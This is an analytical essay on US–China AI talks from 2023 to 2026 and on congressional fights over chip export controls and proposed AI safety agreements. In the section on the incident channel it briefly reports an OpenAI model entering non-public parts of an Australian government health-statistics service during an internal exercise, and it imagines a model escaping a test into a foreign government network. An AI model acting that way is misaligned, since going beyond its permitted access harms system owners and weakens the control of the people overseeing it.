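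Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. In separate summaries of the meeting, the two governments said they would hold talks on AI, which the Americans described as a way to address the risks of advanced systems. The *South China Morning Post* had reported that the presidents would go further and pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Bangkok the following January to hold the talks that spring.

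The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design the chip controls, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over technology restrictions and were not looking for joint research. They wanted to compare how each government saw the dangers of AI. The Chinese delegates used part of the meeting to protest against the restrictions, and the Americans raised Beijing's misuse of AI. The two sides announced no joint result. On the same day, Biden quadrupled the tariff on Chinese electric cars.

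When Sullivan visited Beijing that August, the Chinese foreign ministry said a second round would be held at an appropriate time, but none took place while Biden was president. The two sides' accounts of Geneva suggest that the main obstacle was disagreement over what to discuss. Washington wanted to discuss risks and leave chips out, while Beijing thought American chip policy was the most important topic. Domestic politics may have contributed, since an offer on chips in an election year would have made it easy for Republicans to attack Biden. But his officials had their own reasons to refuse, because they believed that computing power would decide who led in AI. Their beliefs therefore seem to have done more to end the talks than hostility in Congress did.

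Biden's most specific AI agreement with Beijing came in Lima on November 16, 2024, when he and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and to develop military AI prudently. The nuclear commitment was new for China, at least publicly, but it required no change in American policy because the United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022. The agreement included no way to check compliance, and Biden had nine weeks left in office.

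Biden made two promises to Xi about AI when Americans' opinion of China was near its lowest. Congress did not stop either promise, but it gave him no reason to try for something larger.

### Trump's first year back

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the second Trump administration refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and about 60 other signatories endorsed. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned them against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The declaration was not binding and needed no vote in Congress, so Congress could not have stopped the administration from signing.

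That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for global dominance and recommended countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organization for cooperation on AI.

Trump and Xi then agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. According to Fortune (2025), Xi named AI as one of the subjects the countries could work on together, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) highlights Chinese promises on fentanyl chemicals, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. The governments announced no AI talks for another six months.

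### Beijing, May 2026

Trump next met Xi while other parts of the American government were still treating China as an adversary. Two days before Trump landed in Beijing, federal prosecutors unsealed charges against a California mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) also describes government leaks, including an intelligence assessment that China was exploiting the Iran war to gain ground on the United States.

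The leaders met on May 14 and 15. They discussed AI and cybersecurity only lightly, and neither government's summary explicitly mentioned the rivalry over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. News of an AI agreement came out afterwards, first from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed in reply to a question that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

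The two sides wanted different things from better relations. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their summaries of the summit and found that Washington focused on deals, while Beijing set out a doctrine, although both used the phrase "strategic stability". According to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington would not impede China's rise. Chip controls directly impede that rise, so Beijing's interest in AI talks went well beyond safety, as it had in Geneva.

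In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, specialists called the promise of the new channels uncertain. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, crediting the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. By late July, the two governments had not set a date for the AI talks. They planned to discuss the risks of their most powerful models and the tensions caused by competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

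### The September summit and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks under Trump in New York on September 20, 2026, 28 months after the Geneva talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The session was part of their eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

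National security officials and diplomats ran Biden's Geneva talks, while trade negotiators ran Trump's. Bessent was an unlikely architect of the Trump talks, having written that spring that the real danger to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Bessent and He Lifeng met regularly and reported to presidents who wanted results, which probably made agreement easier. Using trade negotiators also tied AI safety to tariffs and soybeans, so a collapse of the trade truce could end the AI talks too. Beijing similarly suspended climate talks in 2022 over Taiwan.

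Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On the morning of their main meeting, Trump said superintelligence would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). The meeting left the issue roughly where it was.

The two governments published separate statements on the outcome, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it in November. The White House called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese government called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. These differences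 matter little in practice, but the use of two names suggests that the governments have probably not drafted much text together.

The summit also produced a two-month extension of the trade truce, Chinese controls on two more fentanyl chemicals, and a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. But it brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability last. On September 28, Beijing called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

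Trump deliberately kept the agreement small. In September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In a November 10 speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue. He said Trump had directed him to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to set up a direct way to report serious incidents. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports these plans alongside new boards for trade and investment. Bessent warned that the two countries' interests would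 not always coincide. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), China's public summary did not list model testing or human authority as topics.

The incident channel resembles a Cold War hotline, but setting it up is easier than using it. If an American company's model broke out of a test and entered a Chinese government network, the company would have to notice and tell Washington, officials would have to decide whether the event was serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing would have to answer, believe the explanation and hold back from retaliating. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a technical failure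 could look like an attack.

The example is realistic. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. Australia, as an ally, could accept that explanation, but Beijing might not have if the service had been Chinese. It is unclear under the September agreement whether Washington would have had to call Beijing in that case.

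The Cold War offers a model for filling this gap. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. In 1971 they signed a binding agreement that specified when to use it, for example after an accidental or unauthorized event that risked a nuclear detonation, or when a warning system detected unidentified objects. The agreement took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. Trump could therefore have sought a binding agreement on AI incidents despite a hostile Congress.

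### Shenzhen and the plans for Miami

According to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, Xi publicly argued for AI cooperation before the next summit, while American chip curbs and the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang threatened to overshadow it. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules on November 16, three days before the presidents met.

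At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reports that he called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed watching. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account names no specific safety mechanism.

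Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent said on CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as ranking this among the trip's major achievements.

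If Bessent's account is right, the promise made in Shenzhen is much broader than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But he described it in three ways in one interview, saying first that humans would be involved in "any" military decision, then that AI would not act alone in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation would be launched without a human. A drone that picks its own target mid-battle would break the first version but might comply with the other two. He also didn't explain what involvement means, and it could mean as little as an officer taking two seconds to approve a target that a computer chose. No text has been published, so each government can choose the version it prefers.

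The exchange planned for November is even harder to assess. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so some of the planned discussion may have taken place there. By December 5, neither government appeared to have published results from a separate session.

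| Date | Step | What they promised | Form | Who led | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley | Study catastrophic and other AI risks together | Signed declaration, not binding | Britain | China did not sign the next summit's ministerial statement |
| Nov 2023 | Woodside | Hold government talks on AI | Separate summaries | Biden and Xi | One meeting |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Nothing new | Separate summaries | Chhabra and Center; Yang | No second round under Biden |
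| Nov 2024 | Lima | Human control over nuclear use | Matching summaries | Biden and Xi | No means of checking |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Start a dialogue on AI | Officials' remarks | Trump and Xi; Bessent | New York talks in September |
| Sept 2026 | Washington | Dialogue and incident channel | Separate statements | Bessent and He | No published thresholds |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's account | Trump and Xi | No published text |

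### What brought the talks about

Trade explains the timing best. There was little chance of talks on AI when American tariffs on China peaked at 145% in April 2025. The Busan truce came that October, and the Beijing summit followed the next May. The AI session took place during trade talks that the truce had kept going. After the May summit, the Council on Foreign Relations listed the commercial deals that marked the détente, including one for 200 Boeing aircraft, and suggested that cooperation on AI safety might follow.

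Washington also needed Beijing more than it had under Biden. China had restricted rare earths in response to the tariffs, and American officials were still trying to restore normal supplies in September 2026. Trump also wanted Chinese help with Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil. Similar needs made George W. Bush softer on China after the September 11 attacks. Trump's change of attitude was also personal. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, he was reviving a policy of opening the Chinese market that he had abandoned in his first term.

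But trade can't explain why the two governments chose to discuss AI, since soybeans would have been an easier subject. By July 2026 officials were planning talks about the risks of frontier models, and in November Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Growing capabilities and visible incidents are a plausible reason for the incident channel, but they explain the original decision to discuss AI less well, since the Australian episode took place the month after the Beijing summit.

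Timing also limits the credit due to recent warnings from AI researchers. The July letter in which AI company employees asked for help to slow development came two months after Trump and Xi agreed to talk. ChinaTechNews notes that prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation for weeks before the September summit. Those calls may have helped put AI near the top of its agenda, as the Atlantic Council argued. Earlier warnings could have influenced the May decision, but they had been accumulating for years, and the two governments held no official talks on AI in the nearly 16 months between Trump's return to office and the Beijing summit. The warnings probably gave negotiators a subject and the terms to discuss it once trade had brought the two governments back to talks.

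Chinese commentators said Washington asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI after signing partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026). This explanation suited Chinese state media, and American officials would not accept it. If it were right, race framing would be a reason to negotiate, since a country that doubts it can win has more to gain from a truce. Trump's behaviour suggests the opposite, because he said he was offering so little in order to preserve the American lead. Bessent argued that this lead was the best defence against Chinese models.

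### Talks amid hostility and talk of a race

Biden and Trump both reached small AI agreements with Xi, which contradicts the strong version of the hostility-first view, that hawks in Washington would have blocked any such agreement. After the Shenzhen summit, Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, called it "a historic embarrassment", but he was attacking Trump's joint meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin, and there was no agreement for senators to vote down. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded in May that strategic competition was unchanged and that future engagement would focus on managing tensions, testing commitments and limiting risks. A hotline for AI accidents fits that description, and even people who are very hostile to Beijing can want one.

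Hostility to China seems to have limited what either president could offer. Beijing mainly wanted relief from chip controls, but Biden's officials refused to discuss them and Trump's tightened them days before the Shenzhen summit, which left little to trade. Congress deserves only part of the blame, though, because officials defended the controls partly with arguments about AI, and Trump himself loosened some of them in return for money.

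Race framing did not prevent talks either, which is a problem for its critics. Trump's administration published a plan called *Winning the Race* and agreed to talk ten months later. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) was still describing a race for AI supremacy in the week before the September summit. The framing more plausibly made the talks shallow. In September 2026 Trump had a willing counterpart, no need for a vote and growing public support for regulation, but he resisted new guardrails, saying he wanted to keep American leadership. That explanation, from the person who made the decision, is the clearest direct evidence that the framing affected an agreement.

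The evidence that rivalry with China drove Trump's position is weaker than it looks. In Shenzhen he also gave a reason unrelated to China, his opposition to "globalist regulation". He had already withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and would probably have resisted international rules on AI even if nobody had called it a race. He may also have cited American leadership because it sounds better than the interests of technology companies.

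It is also unclear whether Beijing would have accepted anything much stricter. Xi asked for coordination, shared standards and human control, all of which leave Chinese developers free to catch up. An agreement to slow AI down would keep China behind, as a limit on nuclear arsenals would, unless it held the Americans back more.

The record best fits the view that the consensus on China was weaker than it looked, at least for promises a president can make alone. Trump could go from 145% tariffs to three friendly summits within 20 months while Congress remained hostile. That freedom also makes the agreements fragile, because they depend on his mood and on a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

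The presidents' next chance to do more is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend. In July, sources told the *South China Morning Post* that Washington had stripped down the G20 agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for the two men to meet (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). Tariff cuts and the future of the truce were reportedly unresolved after Shenzhen. If the truce lapses, the AI dialogue will have to continue without the trade talks that produced it.

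## What Congress did about AI agreements with China

Biden and Trump did not need congressional approval for their promises to Xi on AI. Members of Congress could still have attacked the talks, cut off their funding or passed laws against them, but few tried. Between 2023 and 2026, committees and full chambers voted repeatedly to keep American technology away from China, while members gave their views on AI agreements mostly in letters and interviews. Those views did not divide neatly by party.

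### Before the 2026 summits

Congress seems to have offered little direct opposition to Biden's AI talks with China. In June 2023, ten House Republicans had campaigned against renewing the science agreement with China, but neither the promise at Woodside to hold AI talks nor the Geneva meeting provoked anything as prominent. This is only limited evidence that members accepted the talks, because a one-day meeting with no result gave opponents little to attack, and members may have objected in passing or in private.

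Members of Congress paid more attention to the technology than to agreements with China. Eight days after the US-China AI talks in Geneva, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly for the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it easier for the Commerce Department to control exports of AI models. The bill did not become law.

On nuclear weapons, Congress moved in the same direction as Biden and Xi. In April 2023 three Democrats and a Republican proposed a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons without human control. In the defence act it passed in December 2024, weeks after the two presidents made their promise in Lima, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Members had their own reasons for wanting this, so their support is weak evidence of trust in Beijing, but they were willing to adopt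 a safety rule that China had just endorsed.

The most direct attempt to bar AI research ties came in January 2025, when Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to stop Americans from working on AI with Chinese institutions. It would probably have covered joint research on safety, but it did not advance. Hawley was also concerned about the dangers of AI, and since 2023 had worked with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on proposals to license and test the most powerful models. His record shows that a senator can support strict AI rules at home because of those dangers and still oppose contact with China.

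Democrats often helped lead the effort to deny China chips. In August 2025 six of the party's senior senators, including Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer, urged Trump to reverse his decision to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China for a fee, according to a release from Senator Mark Warner (2025). That November the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Tom Cotton proposed a non-binding resolution in favour of denying China the chips needed for the most advanced models. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) quotes Coons saying that American safety "rests on our ability to win the AI race". The sponsors also quoted Trump's AI Action Plan in support.

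People from the AI industry helped to make that case. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design Biden's chip controls and had since joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that China was investing heavily in every ingredient of AI and lagged meaningfully only in computing power (Chhabra 2025). But that month, after lobbying by Nvidia, congressional leaders left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). The act would have made chipmakers offer their best products to American customers before selling them to China.

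The defence act that did pass, by 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, restricted American investment in Chinese technology, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). The same act set up a committee of senior defence officials to forecast when systems such as AGI would arrive, study what adversaries were building and plan for the risks, according to Lawfare.

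### The chip bills

Supporters of tighter controls returned in 2026 with three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives their terms as of early December.

| Bill | Lead senator | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks, Republican | Ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, limit remote access to them, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
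| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton, Republican | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Republican, with Schumer and two others | Give allies 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking equipment |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the chip-tracking bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. All three bills passed their House committees by large bipartisan majorities, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that supports them. In July Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to put them into the defence bill. According to a summary on Senator Jim Banks's website (2026), Democrats then voted against starting debate on that bill because of the Iran war and its cost,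 so the chip provisions had to wait until after the November elections.

Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the main AI companies and their suppliers, except Anthropic, lobbied hard against the bills. A trade association whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google wrote that chip tracking would strengthen the impression that American products cannot be trusted. Industry groups also said the bills would hand AI supremacy to competitors. Senator Jim Banks used the same kind of argument in favour of the bills, saying in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, also welcomed the bills, and Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*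 praised them as protecting "America's competitive edge".

A scandal seems to have done more than any of these arguments to get the bills moving. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 over an affair with a woman whom American intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. In between, the Republican John Kennedy asked at a Senate Banking Committee meeting whether the affair and the reported smuggling of Nvidia chips threatened national security, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). Spying and smuggling are long-standing complaints that don't depend on any theory about AGI. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment".

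Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the bills for the first time on December 3. Huang testified the same day and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that congressional leaders expected to publish the final defence bill within days. Both chambers must still pass it and Trump must sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says Trump would have to sign it because he wants the military spending. In the same report, the head of an AI safety campaign group gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

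### What hawks objected to

Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, members of Congress pressed him hard, mostly on issues other than AI talks. Senators Chris Coons and Pete Ricketts led a group of 16 senators, seven Democrats and nine Republicans, in a resolution on the growing threat from China. Coons' *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (2026) accuses Beijing of seeking looser chip controls to overtake the United States in AI. Domino Theory reports that the House voted 414 to 0 for a resolution asking Trump to seek the release of Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong democracy campaigner, and that members of both parties signed a letter in favour of a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan. After the summit, ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee accused Trump of failing to advance American interests, but also said that dialogue with China was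 "important to maintain".

When news came out that the two governments would discuss AI, Semafor asked three senators for their views. James Lankford, a conservative Republican from Oklahoma, was in favour because he thought the two leading countries needed some kind of international agreement on limits. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Blumenthal, the Democrat with the longest record of trying to regulate AI, was the most opposed. He doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected the talks to lead to theft of intellectual property, concerns that came from Washington's older disputes with Beijing. Three interviews cannot show how the Senate would vote.

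Senator Jim Banks made the fullest case against an ambitious agreement in a letter to five senior officials on the eve of the summit (*Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He thought it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI with Beijing, and worried that companies might be unable to control superintelligence. But he called the idea of an AI "grand bargain" naive, arguing that China's ruling party had a long history of breaking its commitments and that compliance would be harder to monitor than with nuclear weapons. He also said that America must be first to build AI that surpasses people at AI research, since such systems could improve themselves rapidly.

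The letter contains both explanations that critics and defenders of the AI companies argue over. Distrust of Beijing and the problem of verification would probably have led Senator Banks to reject arms control for AI even if he had never heard of self-improving systems. His belief in a threshold that America must cross first would also have been enough, since nobody who holds that belief would agree to stop short. The idea of that threshold came from AI researchers, who have discussed it for decades.

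Banks proposed a test for what to discuss. America should ask China to adopt a safety policy if America would want to adopt that policy alone for security reasons, even knowing that China might cheat. For example, if America would require its companies to report dangerous incidents whatever China did, it would lose nothing by inviting China to do the same, even if China broke its word. Human control of nuclear weapons also passes the test. A mutual slowdown fails because Banks would not want America to slow down alone. The test therefore allows the easy agreements but excludes those in which a country most needs the other side to keep its promise.

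John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee, took a harder tone before Xi's visit to Washington, writing to Trump on September 18 to warn against concessions. He wanted stronger efforts to keep AI and chipmaking technology from China, no bargaining over Taiwan, and severe consequences for reported Chinese help to Iran. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026), mentions no objection to talks about AI, which suggests that he either accepted them or thought they mattered less than the other issues.

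The harshest attacks on cooperation came from outside Congress. The head of the American Edge Project, for example, criticized Bernie Sanders over the panel with Chinese scientists. Meta funds the group and has an interest in avoiding regulation, so the criticism supports the companies' critics. But Sanders kept calling for international rules, and by autumn many of his colleagues were doing the same.

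### The lawmakers who asked for an agreement

On September 18, the day of Moolenaar's letter, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, asking for sustained talks with China. They wanted shared red lines, a crisis channel, joint work to keep dangerous AI from third parties, and contacts between American and Chinese researchers. Ami Bera, one of the three who led the effort, had praised Cold War steadfastness when the House created its Select Committee. The letter cites a warning that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI had given the week before, as quoted in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The citation is unusually direct evidence that AI researchers helped the case for an agreement, at least by giving its supporters an argument.

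Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, went further on September 23 and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using the most advanced models. The passages quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* cover testing standards, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems and technical means of verification, but do not mention a pause. However, IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) says the senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, to help prevent their use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of an American report, describes a mutual slowdown or even a temporary halt. So the senators raised a pause as an option to consider, but their main request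 was for common rules.

They also cited American and Soviet arms control as proof that rivals can agree on verification. Trump, who had just told the United Nations that he would not stifle American AI, did not take up the idea.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, scheduled a virtual hearing for the same day on an AI safety agreement with China. The announced witnesses included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general. Khanna said that America "urgently" needed an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, according to IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026). He also wrote to the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek to seek a binding and verifiable agreement between them and American laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic had not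 agreed to testify.

Four months earlier, *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, listed Khanna's demands on factory jobs, the Uyghurs, fentanyl and Taiwan. None of the members in it asked for an AI agreement, and one, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wanted export controls to ensure that America "wins the AI competition". By September there were more warnings about AI, though Beijing had become no more trustworthy. Trump and Xi had also agreed to talk, which made it safer for a Democrat to ask for more. An election was close, and public alarm about AI was growing.

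Republicans joined only the narrower requests, and none signed either of these letters. But on September 24 Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, wrote to Trump with an AI working group from the bipartisan caucus they lead. Their letter called for stronger coordination with China on AI testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for AI-assisted attacks on American infrastructure (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). Fitzpatrick and Lankford are only two Republicans, but their position is close to what Banks's test allows and to what Trump then agreed to.

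### Wanting both

Several of the Democrats who asked for an agreement with Beijing were also trying to deny it chips.

| Senator | On chips | On an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | Supports all three bills | Signed the letter asking for a formal agreement |
| Chris Van Hollen, Democrat | Signed a letter against trading away export controls | Led the letter asking for a formal agreement |
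| Andy Kim, Democrat | Co-sponsored the MATCH Act | Open to talks, depending on the details |
| Chuck Schumer, Democrat | Calls chip limits "non-negotiable" | Stressed safeguards at home |
| Jim Banks, Republican | Wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act | Narrow talks only |

Warren demanded the chip bills at a news conference the same day the 17 senators sent their letter. She and Van Hollen had both signed an earlier protest against suspending export controls in trade talks, recorded in Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*.

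There is a good precedent for restricting technology sales to a rival while negotiating with it. The United States and its allies did so with the Soviet Union throughout the decades in which Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons. But the Soviets built their missiles largely without American parts, whereas Chinese developers want American chips, and Beijing has asked for relief from the export controls in AI talks since Geneva. The AI OVERWATCH Act would prevent the president from granting that relief for at least 18 months. Some of the senators who most wanted a deal were therefore voting to give up part of what the United States could offer for one. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's protest against the bills.

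Their best reply is that modest agreements on incidents or testing need no such concession, as the September summit showed. A ban with an end date is also something to bargain with. Chip tracking might even help, because many schemes for verifying a limit on AI begin by locating large groups of chips. But Beijing probably wouldn't trust American trackers. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips sold to China had tracking or shutdown features.

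Pollsters have asked voters more clearly about chips than about agreements with China. A Reagan Institute survey published on December 3, 2026 found that 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Asked what chip trade policy should put first, 64% chose keeping China from a military advantage in AI and 24% chose letting American companies sell abroad. Third Way found that 69% want to work with China where interests align, but that finding does not mention AI. Good polling on an AI agreement with China is scarce, and a useful question would have to specify what America would give up and how inspectors would check on Beijing. The polls are at least compatible with Warren's position that the country should both restrict chip sales and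 seek an agreement.

### What an agreement would need, and what the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but a treaty still needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators were present, a party with 53 seats, for example, would need 14 votes from the other side. No Republican senator signed the September letter.

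Congress can also approve a binding agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 with the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States takes on an obligation to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way, so a serious limit on military AI would probably need one or the other. Legislation passes by simple majorities, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. The party with 53 seats would then need seven Republicans instead of the 14 a treaty would require.

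The 1972 vote also shows that a suspicious Congress can set conditions for its approval. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted Moscow, attached a demand that no later treaty limit the United States to lower levels of long-range nuclear forces than the Soviet Union. Congress today might demand more than equality in an AI agreement with China, because equal limits would end the American lead.

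An agreement to slow down would need a domestic law. The president can promise Xi that American companies will pause, but he has no general power to license the training of AI models. A company could also challenge an order to pause in court. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, and Trump cancelled the requirement. Democrats could pass testing and reporting rules that a president could later offer to align with China's, but Trump could veto them, and Congress cannot make him negotiate.

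Control of the committees matters sooner. Warren is in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and Maria Cantwell, another signer, to lead the Commerce Committee. Gregory Meeks, who led the House letter, would chair Foreign Affairs. Khanna could chair the Select Committee if the new House renews it, and could then call official hearings and seek subpoenas for companies that decline to appear. Democrats could also change the annual spending law that keeps the White House science office from working with China. But Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which would consider any treaty, is retiring. Coons, who is next in seniority and wants America to win the AI race, may therefore become its chairman.

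If Congress passes the chip ban in December 2026, the ban's first 18 months will end around June 2028. Democrats will still control both houses then and could make any extension depend on whether Beijing has accepted limits on AI.
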